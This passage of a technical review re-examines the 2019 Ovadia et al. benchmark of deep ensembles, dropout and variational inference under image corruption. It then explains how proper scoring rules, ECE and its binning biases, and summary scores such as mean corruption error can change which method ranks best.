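| MultiSWAG | About $M(K+2)P - P$ | $M \times S$ | As for SWAG, plus $M$ | As for SWAG |
| Last-layer Laplace | Covariance of the last-layer weights | 1, plus $S$ draws of the last layer | Strength of the prior, form of the covariance, $S$ | None |

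## The 2019 comparison and its finding for deep ensembles

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differ from the training data. Their study is the usual source for the claim that deep ensembles do best under corruption, and many later researchers copied its test.

### Design

The image experiments covered seven methods: a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, deep ensembles of ten members, MC dropout, mean-field VI, and two variants that reduce computation by applying dropout or VI only to the last layer. They did not include SNGP, BatchEnsemble or IVON, which came later.

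The researchers trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90. The only augmentation was random mirroring and cropping. Methods that rely on random draws averaged over 128 draws for each image. The tests used the clean test images and 80 corrupted versions of them, covering 16 corruption types at five severities.

These corruption types differ from the standard 15. The list in the study's code has 17 types, one more than the paper reports. It includes all four extra types but omits motion blur and snow. A later study's averages over the standard 15 types are therefore not directly comparable with the 2019 averages.

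For CIFAR-10, the researchers tuned each method with an automatic search for the settings that gave the highest log-likelihood on 10,000 images kept out of training. They preferred log-likelihood to accuracy because it also depends on the quality of the predicted probabilities. The settings in Google Research's code differ widely between methods. The plain network trained on batches of 7 images, MC dropout on batches of 5, and VI on batches of 107. The dropout rate was only about 5.5%. The researchers did not run this search on ImageNet.

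### Results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Each method has one score for each corrupted version of the test set, and the paper's tables give the median and quartiles of these scores. A quarter of the scores lie below the lower quartile, and a quarter lie above the upper quartile. Lower is better for all three measures. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | NLL, median | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
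|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.747 | 1.120 | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.871 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.653 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.771 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.823 | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.728 | 1.086 | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
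| Last-layer VI | 0.431 | 0.732 | 1.158 | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 |

The original paper contains two slips that matter to anyone reusing its tables. Its Brier score formula divides by the number of classes, which would make 0.2 the worst possible score on CIFAR-10. The published values are far higher, so they must have been calculated without this division. The labels for the lower and upper quartiles of the CIFAR-10 NLL are also swapped.

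Deep ensembles had the best Brier score and NLL at the median and at both quartiles. Their median Brier score was 30% lower than the plain network's, while dropout's was 18% lower. They also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images.

The ranking by ECE is different. Dropout, temperature scaling and VI had lower ECE than the ensembles at the lower quartile, which mostly reflects mild corruptions. At the median, dropout matched or slightly beat the ensembles, with an ECE of 0.034 against 0.037. The ensembles had a clear lead only at the upper quartile, where severe corruptions dominate. Dropout can match the ensembles on ECE and still have a worse Brier score because the Brier score also depends on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

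Temperature scaling helped less when the corruption was more severe. It reduced the plain network's ECE by about 60% at the lower quartile but by less than 40% at the upper quartile. The correction was fitted on clean images and was too small for badly damaged ones.

On ImageNet, the ensembles' lead was more consistent:

| Method | Brier, median | NLL, median | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
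|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.733 | 2.912 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.726 | 2.837 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.667 | 2.446 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| MC dropout | 0.754 | 3.046 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.723 | 2.858 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer VI | 0.766 | 3.504 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Dropout again had the lowest ECE at the lower quartile, but the ensembles had a lower ECE at the median and less than half of dropout's at the upper quartile. The ensembles' Brier score was 9% lower than the plain network's, a much smaller improvement than on CIFAR-10. Full mean-field VI is missing because the researchers found it difficult to get working at this scale.

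The paper reports that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. On ImageNet, dropout did have a better ECE than temperature scaling and last-layer dropout, but the claim does not hold for its other scores. Dropout's Brier score and NLL were worse than even the plain network's at the median and both quartiles.

The researchers also varied the number of ensemble members, and the number of random draws for dropout and VI, on images corrupted with Gaussian blur. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five gave most of the benefit. Dropout and VI improved little beyond five draws.

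### Why MNIST gave a different winner

The study also included MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The researchers rotated the digits or moved them sideways instead of adding noise or blur. VI had the lowest accuracy on the undistorted test digits, but under strong distortion it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. It was less confident than the other methods overall and made fewer confident mistakes.

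NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews, and one reviewer asked why VI did well on MNIST and poorly on everything else. The study cannot answer this, because the method changed along with the dataset. The MNIST network was a small LeNet in which every layer had random weights, trained with Flipout. For CIFAR-10, the researchers described VI in deep residual networks as "non-trivial" and made several changes:

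- Only one layer in each residual branch had random weights. A ResNet-20 has nine such branches with two layers each, so about half of its layers kept ordinary fixed weights.
- They removed batch normalisation.
- They replaced the usual activation function, ReLU, with SELU, which helps to keep signals at a steady scale without batch normalisation.
- They learned the width of the prior from the training data and tuned the initial values of the variational layers with particular care.

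The median Brier score of 0.363 therefore comes from a partly variational network with a different design from the networks it was compared with. VI over all the weights of a standard ResNet-20 might score better or worse.

### How the finding spread

The paper concluded, fairly cautiously, that deep ensembles "seem to perform the best across most metrics". In a January 2020 summary for a wider audience, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, two of the paper's authors, wrote more confidently that ensembles outperformed all the other methods tested. They also warned that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". In the paper's tables, that happened with advertising data, but on both image collections the scaled network had better scores than the unscaled one at the median and at both quartiles.

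Wen and colleagues stated the finding even more strongly in their BatchEnsemble paper. They reported that ensembles had the best accuracy and ECE in the 2019 comparison and significantly outperformed dropout. For ECE on CIFAR-10, this holds only for the severe corruptions.

Later papers also reused all or part of the test. *Deep Ensembles* (2019), which studied why independently trained networks make different predictions, took its measures for corrupted images from the 2019 comparison. Wen and colleagues used the same kind of box plots. In 2021, Google Research's *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* presented a software library that merged the 2019 benchmark with two others and covered 19 methods on nine datasets. Zamyatin and colleagues still followed the 2019 protocol in 2026.

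### The argument for deep ensembles

To conclude from these results that deep ensembles are the best method under corruption, one needs five premises:

1. Deep ensembles have better scores on corrupted images than the other methods.
2. The methods had equal preparation, from network design to confidence correction.
3. The ensembles' larger number of weights does not explain their lead.
4. The lead is larger than the differences between runs of the same method.
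5. The ranking also holds for other datasets, network designs and kinds of damage.

#### Better scores

The evidence for deep ensembles is strong on accuracy, Brier score and NLL, where they came first on both image collections. On ECE, the claim has to be qualified by severity, because someone who expects mild damage and cares only about calibration could cite the same tables in favour of dropout. The study also compared the ensembles with only six alternatives, which did not include SNGP.

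#### Equal preparation

On CIFAR-10, the plain network, dropout and the ensembles were compared on nearly equal terms. All three used the same ResNet-20 design, and the search selected their settings by the same criterion. Their batch sizes differed, but this is not unfair in itself, because a method may need its own settings to work well. Dropout also had enough passes, since Wen and colleagues found no significant difference between 128 passes and 8.

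The comparison with VI was less equal because of the changes to its network. VI also used batches about 15 times as large as the plain network's, so it received about a fifteenth as many weight updates over the same number of passes through the data.

On ImageNet, the lack of a hyperparameter search matters most for dropout. An ensemble of plain networks can use the plain network's established settings. Dropout also needs a suitable rate, and it may need a larger network to make up for the units it switches off. Its poor Brier score could come from the method itself or from the choice of rate and network size.

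The comparison also applied temperature scaling only to the plain network. The tables therefore compare a temperature-scaled single network with unscaled ensembles, dropout and VI. They do not show how the methods would rank if each had been scaled with its own temperature.

#### Number of weights

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, and the reviewer who asked about MNIST also asked whether this alone could explain the ensembles' success. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters (the small pattern detectors of a convolutional network) in each layer of the plain and dropout networks. Under medium to severe corruption, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals.

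This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that any additional weights would have helped as much. But the widened network was still smaller than the ensemble. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so doubling the width gives a network about four times as many weights, whereas the ensemble had ten times as many. The researchers also reported no such test for ImageNet, and width is only one way to enlarge a network. Models with the same number of weights can also require different amounts of computation.

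Another objection is that ensembles do well on corrupted images only because they are better classifiers in general. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) found that ensembles' scores on shifted data were about what the trend among single networks would predict from the ensembles' scores on familiar data. If that is right, the ensembles' lead is real, but a single network that scores as well on clean images should do about as well on corrupted ones.

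#### Differences between runs

The study's best-known figures are box plots of accuracy and ECE at each severity. Each box covers the middle half of the results across the 16 corruption types, and the lines beyond it extend to the best and worst type. A tall box means some corruptions are much harder than others. The boxes don't show how the results would change if the researchers retrained the method from different random starts.

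The overlap between the ensembles' boxes and those of other methods is therefore not a reason to dismiss the ensembles' lead. All the methods faced the same corruptions, and one could be better on every type even if the boxes overlapped almost completely. A gap between two boxes is also not evidence that the result is repeatable.

For MNIST, Ovadia and colleagues plotted the standard error over ten runs. The paper leaves out the variation between runs for CIFAR-10, but they released predictions from five independently trained models per method, so others can calculate it. For ImageNet, they released only one set of predictions per method.

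The later test by Zamyatin and colleagues gives an idea of the likely variation. They used a ResNet-18, ensembles of four and four dropout passes, and ran everything with five seeds. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 1.68 ± 0.05 | 0.206 ± 0.009 |
| MC dropout | 57.8% ± 0.2 | 2.05 ± 0.08 | 0.251 ± 0.009 |

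The ensembles' leads in NLL and ECE are well outside these intervals, while the two methods have similar accuracy. If the variation in 2019 was similar, the ensembles' advantage under severe corruption was probably not due to chance. The 0.003 difference in median ECE between dropout and ensembles is too small to rank them.

#### Other datasets, networks and kinds of damage

Ovadia and colleagues tested on non-image data more than most later studies did. Ensembles also came first when the researchers mixed unfamiliar material into tests on newsgroup messages and on bacterial DNA. The results were less clear for predicting clicks on advertisements, where the researchers replaced a growing share of the information about each advertisement with random values. Ensembles had the best median Brier score, at 0.366 against 0.373 for dropout, but dropout overtook them once more than 60% of the values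 were random. The ensembles' median ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than the plain network's 0.097 and clearly worse than dropout's 0.085.

Together with the MNIST result, this means that the best method varied with the data even within the study. The evidence on corrupted photographs comes from two residual networks trained from scratch and tested on software-generated corruptions. The result is particularly hard to extend to newer pretrained networks that start out underconfident. Averaging members that disagree lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident network but can worsen the calibration of an underconfident one.

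## What the scores measure

Median ECE and the Brier score ranked dropout and deep ensembles differently on corrupted CIFAR-10 in the 2019 comparison. Deciding which score should count in a ranking requires knowing what each one measures.

### Definitions

Take $N$ test images. For image $n$, let $p_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of class $k$, $y_n$ the true class, $\hat{y}_n$ the predicted class and $\hat{p}_n$ the confidence. Accuracy is the share of images with $\hat{y}_n = y_n$. The next two scores are averages over images, and lower is better for both:

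$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \ln p_{n y_n}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{k}\big(p_{nk} - \mathbb{1}[y_n = k]\big)^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[y_n = k]$ stands for 1 if $k$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. For ECE, the software sorts the images into $B$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, where $n_b$ is the number of images in bin $b$:

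$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier gives a foggy photograph probabilities of 0.60 for "frog", 0.32 for "bird" and 0.08 for "cat". If the photograph shows a frog, the NLL is 0.51 and the Brier score is 0.27. If it shows a cat, the scores are 2.53 and 1.31. The NLL depends only on the true class's probability, while the Brier score also depends on how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the other classes. If "bird" and "cat" had 0.20 each, the Brier score for a photograph of a frog would fall to 0.24.

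Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. If a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class, lowering the true class's probability from 1% to 0.01% doubles the NLL from 4.6 to 9.2, but raises the Brier score only from 1.96 to almost 2, its maximum.

### Proper scoring rules

A score is *proper* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can do no better, on average, than to report them. It is *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such rules encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest. For a loss $L(p, k)$, where $p$ is the report, $k$ the outcome and $q$ the true distribution, propriety means

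$$\sum_k q_k\,L(q, k) \;\le\; \sum_k q_k\,L(p, k) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper. For the Brier score, a short calculation gives the expected value

$$\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \sum_k q_k(1 - q_k).$$

The second sum does not depend on the reported probabilities, and the first is zero only if $p = q$. For NLL, the corresponding penalty is the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$.

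Suppose 70% of a set of blurred images show a cat and 30% show a dog, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two. The table gives the expected losses for different reported probabilities. One of the losses, 1 minus the probability of the true class, looks reasonable but is not proper.

| Reported probability of "cat" | NLL | Brier | 1 − probability of true class | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
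| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The improper loss is lowest for a forecaster who claims certainty. The error rate is the same in every row, so accuracy cannot be used to distinguish honest from exaggerated confidence. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) therefore describes misclassification error as proper but not strictly proper.

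ECE is not a proper score. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the test cases. One forecaster reports every probability correctly, and a second always says 0.5. Both are calibrated, so their measured ECE differs from zero only by chance. The first forecaster's cases are spread over many bins, so each bin has fewer cases and a noisier accuracy, while the second's all fall into one bin. With 15 bins, the first forecaster's expected ECE is nearly four times the second's.

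### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

The Brier score divides into three parts. Put all images with the same predictive distribution $p_g$ into one group $g$ of $n_g$ images. Let $\bar{y}_{gk}$ be the share of class $k$ in that group and $\bar{y}_k$ its share in the whole test set. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\sum_k(\bar{y}_{gk}-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\sum_k(p_{gk}-\bar{y}_{gk})^2}_{\text{reliability}}$$

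*Uncertainty* depends only on how common the classes are. It is 0.9 for CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes and 0.999 for ImageNet's thousand. Corruption does not change the labels, so it does not change uncertainty. *Resolution* is high if the predictions separate images of different classes. *Reliability* is a squared calibration error, so despite its name a lower value is better.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.88 on every image and divides the rest equally among the other nine. For each predicted class, it is right on 56% of the images, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other classes. Its resolution is 0.235 and its reliability term is 0.114, so its Brier score is 0.9 − 0.235 + 0.114 = 0.779. Lowering its confidence to 0.56 would remove the reliability term and reduce the score to 0.665. Any further improvement would require separating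 the classes better.

Temperature scaling maps different predictive distributions to different distributions, so the groups stay the same and only the reliability term can change. If one method scores better than another partly because of its resolution, temperature scaling the other method cannot remove that part of the difference.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that the same decomposition works for any strictly proper score. For NLL on CIFAR-10, the uncertainty term is $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$.

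Two photographs rarely get exactly the same probabilities, so researchers have to estimate resolution and reliability by pooling similar predictions or fitting a recalibration function. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* reports that researchers still dispute the exact form of these terms after half a century. It recalibrates the forecasts and counts the resulting improvement in the score as miscalibration. Published values for these terms are comparable only if the researchers estimated them in the same way.

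### A forecaster that ignores the image

The calibrated but useless forecaster that gives every CIFAR-10 class a probability of 0.1 is a good test for any score. If the software breaks the ten-way tie by always choosing the first class, the forecaster is right on 10% of the images:

| Score | Perfect classifier | Always 10% per class | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 10% | 1,000 of 10,000 images |
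| NLL | 0 | 2.303 | $-\ln 0.1$ |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.9 | $0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2$ |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | One bin with confidence 0.1 and accuracy 0.1 |

This forecaster has the same ECE as a perfect classifier but different values of the other scores. Its NLL and Brier score are also the values at which resolution and reliability cancel out. If a classifier's NLL is above 2.303, miscalibration raises the NLL more than distinguishing the classes lowers it.

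Real networks can have a worse NLL than the forecaster that gives every class a probability of 10%. At severity 5 of CIFAR-10-C, the single ResNet-18 that Zamyatin and colleagues tested was right on 55.8% of the images, but its NLL was 2.545, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.142 over five seeds. Correct predictions add little to the NLL if they are confident. If they added nothing here, the wrong ones would average about 5.8, as if the network had typically given the true class a probability of 0.3%.

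The network's predictions still contain far more information than the uniform forecast. Suppose we kept its predicted classes, set every confidence to 0.558 (its accuracy on the corrupted images), and split the remaining probability equally among the other classes. The NLL would be 1.66, about the same as the 1.68 of the four-member deep ensemble in that experiment. A user would not normally know this accuracy, but the calculation shows that a large gap in NLL can come almost entirely from confidence.

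### How bins and sample size affect ECE

The true calibration error is a property of the classifier and the kind of images. The ECE in a paper estimates it, and the binning can make this estimate too high or too low.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.80 to 0.87. Half of its images have a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.91, and the other half have a confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.76. Each half is off by 0.10, but the bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 0.835, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) lists this cancellation among the flaws of ECE. It also points out that networks are usually very confident, so one or two of the equally wide bins often contain most of the images.

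Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. With few images in a bin, its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, and the absolute value turns every difference into a positive error. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with an accuracy of $a$ in every bin and equally full bins, the expected ECE is roughly

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,B}{N}}$$

At an accuracy of 60%, this gives:

| Test images | 5 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins |
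|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

A perfectly calibrated model has a true expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its measured ECE on a finite set of images can be higher by chance. The lowest median ECEs in the 2019 comparison were between 0.03 and 0.04 on sets of 10,000 images, so chance could account for a noticeable part of them.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating classifiers with a known true calibration error. They matched the simulations to the confidences of ten real networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The standard ECE, which uses equally wide bins, usually 15, was too high or too low depending on the number of images and bins. The best number of bins grew with the number of images. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated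 classifiers.

This can make differences between methods look smaller than they are. With 1,000 images and 15 bins, the calibrated classifier in the table has an expected ECE of 0.048. A classifier that is overconfident by 0.05 in every bin has an expected ECE of 0.064, so the measured gap is 0.016, about a third of the true gap of 0.05.

In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 images to reliably detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 images, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 images for each corruption type and severity, so small differences in ECE on one of these sets mean little.

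### Corrections for ECE

The simplest correction is to put the same number of images in each bin. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, this consistently reduced the bias of all three binned estimators they tried. One of these, the debiased estimator, also subtracts an estimate of the chance error in each bin. Another, which they proposed, keeps adding bins as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next. It had the lowest bias in realistic simulations, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated classifiers. They also used each measure to choose a recalibration method for the ten networks. The usual ECE led to the best choice for three networks, and the new estimator for seven.

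Nixon and colleagues addressed another limitation, which is that ECE considers only the top class. Their *adaptive calibration error* covers the probabilities of all $K$ classes. For each class, it sorts the images by the probability of that class and cuts them into $R$ equally large groups:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big|\text{acc}(r,k) - \text{conf}(r,k)\big|$$

Here $\text{acc}(r,k)$ is the share of images in group $r$ that belong to class $k$, and $\text{conf}(r,k)$ is the average probability for that class. With a thousand classes, most of these probabilities are close to zero and dilute the average. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01, which adds another setting that papers must report.

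The correction by Lu and colleagues uses squares in place of absolute values. With $z_n = 1$ for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, it is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b}\Big(\sum_{n \in b}(\hat{p}_n - z_n)\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\,(1 - \text{accuracy})$$

The variances of independent images add up to the same total regardless of grouping, so coarser probabilities no longer give an advantage. The small second term stops a forecaster from gaining by naming a less likely class. Lu and colleagues tested saved versions of a small network on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling. With the usual measure, the relation between calibration error and classification error at 5 bins was the reverse of that at 2,000. With the corrected measure, more accurate versions also had lower calibration errors for every number of bins.

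That stability arises because, for a calibrated classifier, the expected value of the corrected measure is a proper score divided by $N$, so the measure ranks such classifiers much as a proper score would. The guarantee covers only nearly calibrated classifiers, and many networks are far from calibrated at severity 5.

A different approach avoids bins altogether. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure how much recalibration would improve the predictions:

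1. Divide the test set into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function on four of them.
3. Apply it to the fifth and record how much a suitable proper loss falls.
4. Repeat this for each part and average the results.

On average, the estimate is at most the true calibration error, because no recalibration function can beat the best possible one. On classifiers for tabular data with more than two classes, the estimate was too high in 5 to 10% of trials, compared with 99% for an older method based on smoothing. However, it tends to be too low. The typical estimate was about 72% of the true error for absolute differences and 30% for squared ones. Berta and colleagues did not test it on corrupted images.

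*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of binned ECE is also biased, and that the bias vanishes only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images. It proposes a measure based on ranking the predictions.

### Signed ECE

ECE gives the size of the errors but not their direction. Seligmann and colleagues proposed dropping the absolute value:

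$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big)$$

The sum simplifies to accuracy minus average confidence over the whole test set, so a negative value means that a classifier is mostly overconfident and a positive value means that it is mostly underconfident. Because the bins cancel out, the score needs no choice of bins and has no upward bias. Its standard error on 10,000 images is only about 0.005.

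Opposite errors cancel out in signed ECE, so a classifier that is overconfident by 0.10 on half the images and underconfident by 0.10 on the other half scores zero. For this reason, Seligmann and colleagues always report both ECE and signed ECE. In their experiments, the two usually had similar magnitudes, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions.

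Averaging tends to lower confidence, so an ensemble is likely to be better calibrated than a single network with a signed ECE of −0.10, but may be worse calibrated than one with a signed ECE of +0.10. The unsigned ECE is 0.10 or more in both cases. The method by Berta and colleagues shows both kinds of error within one classifier by splitting the calibration error of the top class into an overconfident and an underconfident part that add up to the total.

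### How the score changes the ranking

Even two versions of ECE can produce opposite rankings. Nixon and colleagues compared an ImageNet classifier before and after *histogram binning*, which replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed for its bin on held-out images. They also tried a version that does this separately for each class:

| Measure | No recalibration | Histogram binning | Histogram binning per class |
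|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ECE computed per class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

Each method does best on the measure that resembles its own procedure. The per-class method, for example, is the best of the three by the per-class measure but worse than no recalibration by ordinary expected calibration error (ECE). On ten CIFAR-10 networks, the rankings from different calibration measures had average correlations of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

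NLL and the Brier score can also disagree, although both are strictly proper. Suppose classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on every image, while classifier B gives it 0.8 on 95% of the images and 0.0001 on the rest. If the remaining probability always goes to one other class, B has a much better Brier score than A (0.18 versus 0.32) but a worse NLL (0.67 versus 0.51).

Whether B's rare but severe errors should outweigh its better performance overall depends on the application. Ovadia and colleagues warn that NLL can overemphasise very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. The Brier score's insensitivity matters less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where all classes are equally common in the test set.

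### Mismatched conventions between papers

Some researchers divide the summed Brier score by the number of classes. This does not change how methods rank within a paper, but it makes scores ten times smaller on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times smaller on ImageNet. A forecaster that assigns 10% to every CIFAR-10 class scores 0.9 without the division and 0.09 with it, which helps to identify the convention a paper uses.

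The 2019 study's formula divides the score by the number of classes, but its tables report the sum without that division. If someone followed the formula and divided new results by ten before comparing them with the tables, the new results would look much better than they are.

The swapped quartile labels for NLL on CIFAR-10 can also mislead readers. With the labels corrected, the plain network's upper quartile is 2.356, so on about a quarter of the corrupted test sets its NLL was worse than 2.303, the score of a forecaster that gives every class a 10% probability.

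The study's definition of ECE contains a slip: as written, it bins images by the probability of the true class instead of the predicted class, which is the usual definition. In such cases, published code is a better guide than the formula to how the score was computed.

Zamyatin and colleagues computed ECE with 15 equally wide bins and averaged the absolute gaps, while Roelofs and colleagues took the square root of the average squared gap. With the same bins, the second value is never smaller than the first. Neither can be compared with a published ECE unless the paper states its bins and formula.

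### Which scores can rank methods

NLL and the Brier score can both be used to rank methods, because no method can improve its expected score by distorting correct probabilities. A lead on both is stronger evidence than a lead on one. If the two scores rank methods differently, the first thing to check is whether the NLL is dominated by a few images whose true class was given an extremely small probability. Someone who needs only the predicted class can rank methods by accuracy.

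A hospital that sends scans for a second reading when confidence is below 0.9 needs confidence values that are calibrated and that separate easy scans from hard ones. Calibration means that about 90% of predictions made with 0.9 confidence are correct. Neither proper score isolates this property, which is a reasonable argument for ranking methods by calibration alone. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) likewise says that squared error encourages honest reports but does not measure calibration. However, a method that gave every scan a confidence equal to the method's average accuracy would have an ECE of zero and would not help the hospital choose which scans to send.

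ECE and signed ECE are therefore better for describing a ranking than for deciding it. They can show whether a method with a poor Brier score is overconfident or underconfident, and roughly by how much. The reliability term of the Brier score is more useful because it is in the same units as the score and shows how much of a method's deficit better calibration could remove.

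## Summarising results over corruptions and severities

A method tested on all 19 corruption types at all five severities has 95 Brier scores, 95 NLLs and 95 ECEs. To rank methods, researchers usually reduce each set of 95 to one number or a few. Most of these summaries are weighted averages. If $L_{cs}$ is the score for corruption type $c$ at severity $s$, they have the form

$$\bar{L} = \sum_c \sum_s w_{cs} L_{cs}, \qquad \sum_c \sum_s w_{cs} = 1$$

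The weights $w_{cs}$ represent how much each combination of corruption and severity matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as in the real world. Under that definition, the weights would be frequencies, but nobody knows these frequencies for photographs in general. The plain mean gives every combination the same weight, as if severe frosted glass were as common as a slight change in brightness. Someone who runs a camera at night has good reason to choose other weights.

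### Means, quartiles and mean corruption error

The plain mean over corruption types and severities is easy to compute and reproduce. A curve with one mean per severity keeps more information, because it shows whether one method overtakes another as the damage increases. Quartiles describe the typical test set and the easier and harder ones. However, two methods may reach their upper quartiles on different corruptions, so the difference between those quartiles may not be a comparison on the same images.

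ECE also depends on whether the researcher computes it for each corruption and then averages, or pools all the images first. Suppose a network is overconfident by 0.10 on noisy images and underconfident by 0.10 on bright ones. Averaging the two ECEs gives 0.10, but if the images are pooled, the two errors can cancel out within the bins and leave an ECE near zero. Accuracy, NLL and the Brier score are averages over images, so both methods give the same result when the test sets are equally large.

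*Mean corruption error* (mCE) is the original summary score for ImageNet-C. It compares a network's error rates $E_{cs}$ with those of a reference network, AlexNet, which dates from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{cs}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{cs}^{\text{AlexNet}}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_c$$

To compute mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. They add that "any baseline will do", and that a baseline with 100% error would give the plain mean. Papers usually give mCE as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

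However, the choice of baseline affects the weights. AlexNet's average error, calculated from their figures, is about 56% for brightness and 89% for Gaussian noise. Lowering a network's error by one percentage point therefore improves its mCE about 1.6 times as much on brightness as on Gaussian noise. A different baseline could reverse the ranking of two methods that do well on different corruptions.

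*Relative mCE* first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures how much corruption adds to the error. A ResNet-50 has a much better mCE than AlexNet (76.7 against 100) but a slightly worse relative mCE (105.0 against 100). The ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its error starts lower and rises more. Relative mCE cannot rank methods on its own, because a classifier that chose the same class for every image would have a perfect score of zero.

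Neither version uses the predicted probabilities. Researchers could divide Brier scores by a reference network's scores in the same way, but doing so with ECE would be risky. If the reference network had an ECE of 0.02 on one corruption and 0.20 on another, the first corruption would get ten times the weight of the second. Much of a value as small as 0.02 could also be due to chance.

### An example in which the winner changes

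Suppose two methods have the following error rates on three corruptions, each at a mild and a severe level:

| Method | Brightness, mild | Brightness, severe | Blur, mild | Blur, severe | Noise, mild | Noise, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 30% | 33% | 55% | 42% | 62% |
| B | 12% | 20% | 30% | 54% | 40% | 94% |

Suppose also that a reference network has average errors of 50% on brightness, 80% on blur and 90% on noise. The summaries are then:

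| Summary | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 41.0% | 41.7% | A |
| Median of the six values | 37.5% | 35.0% | B |
| Mean, mild only | 33.0% | 27.3% | B |
| Mean, severe only | 49.0% | 56.0% | A |
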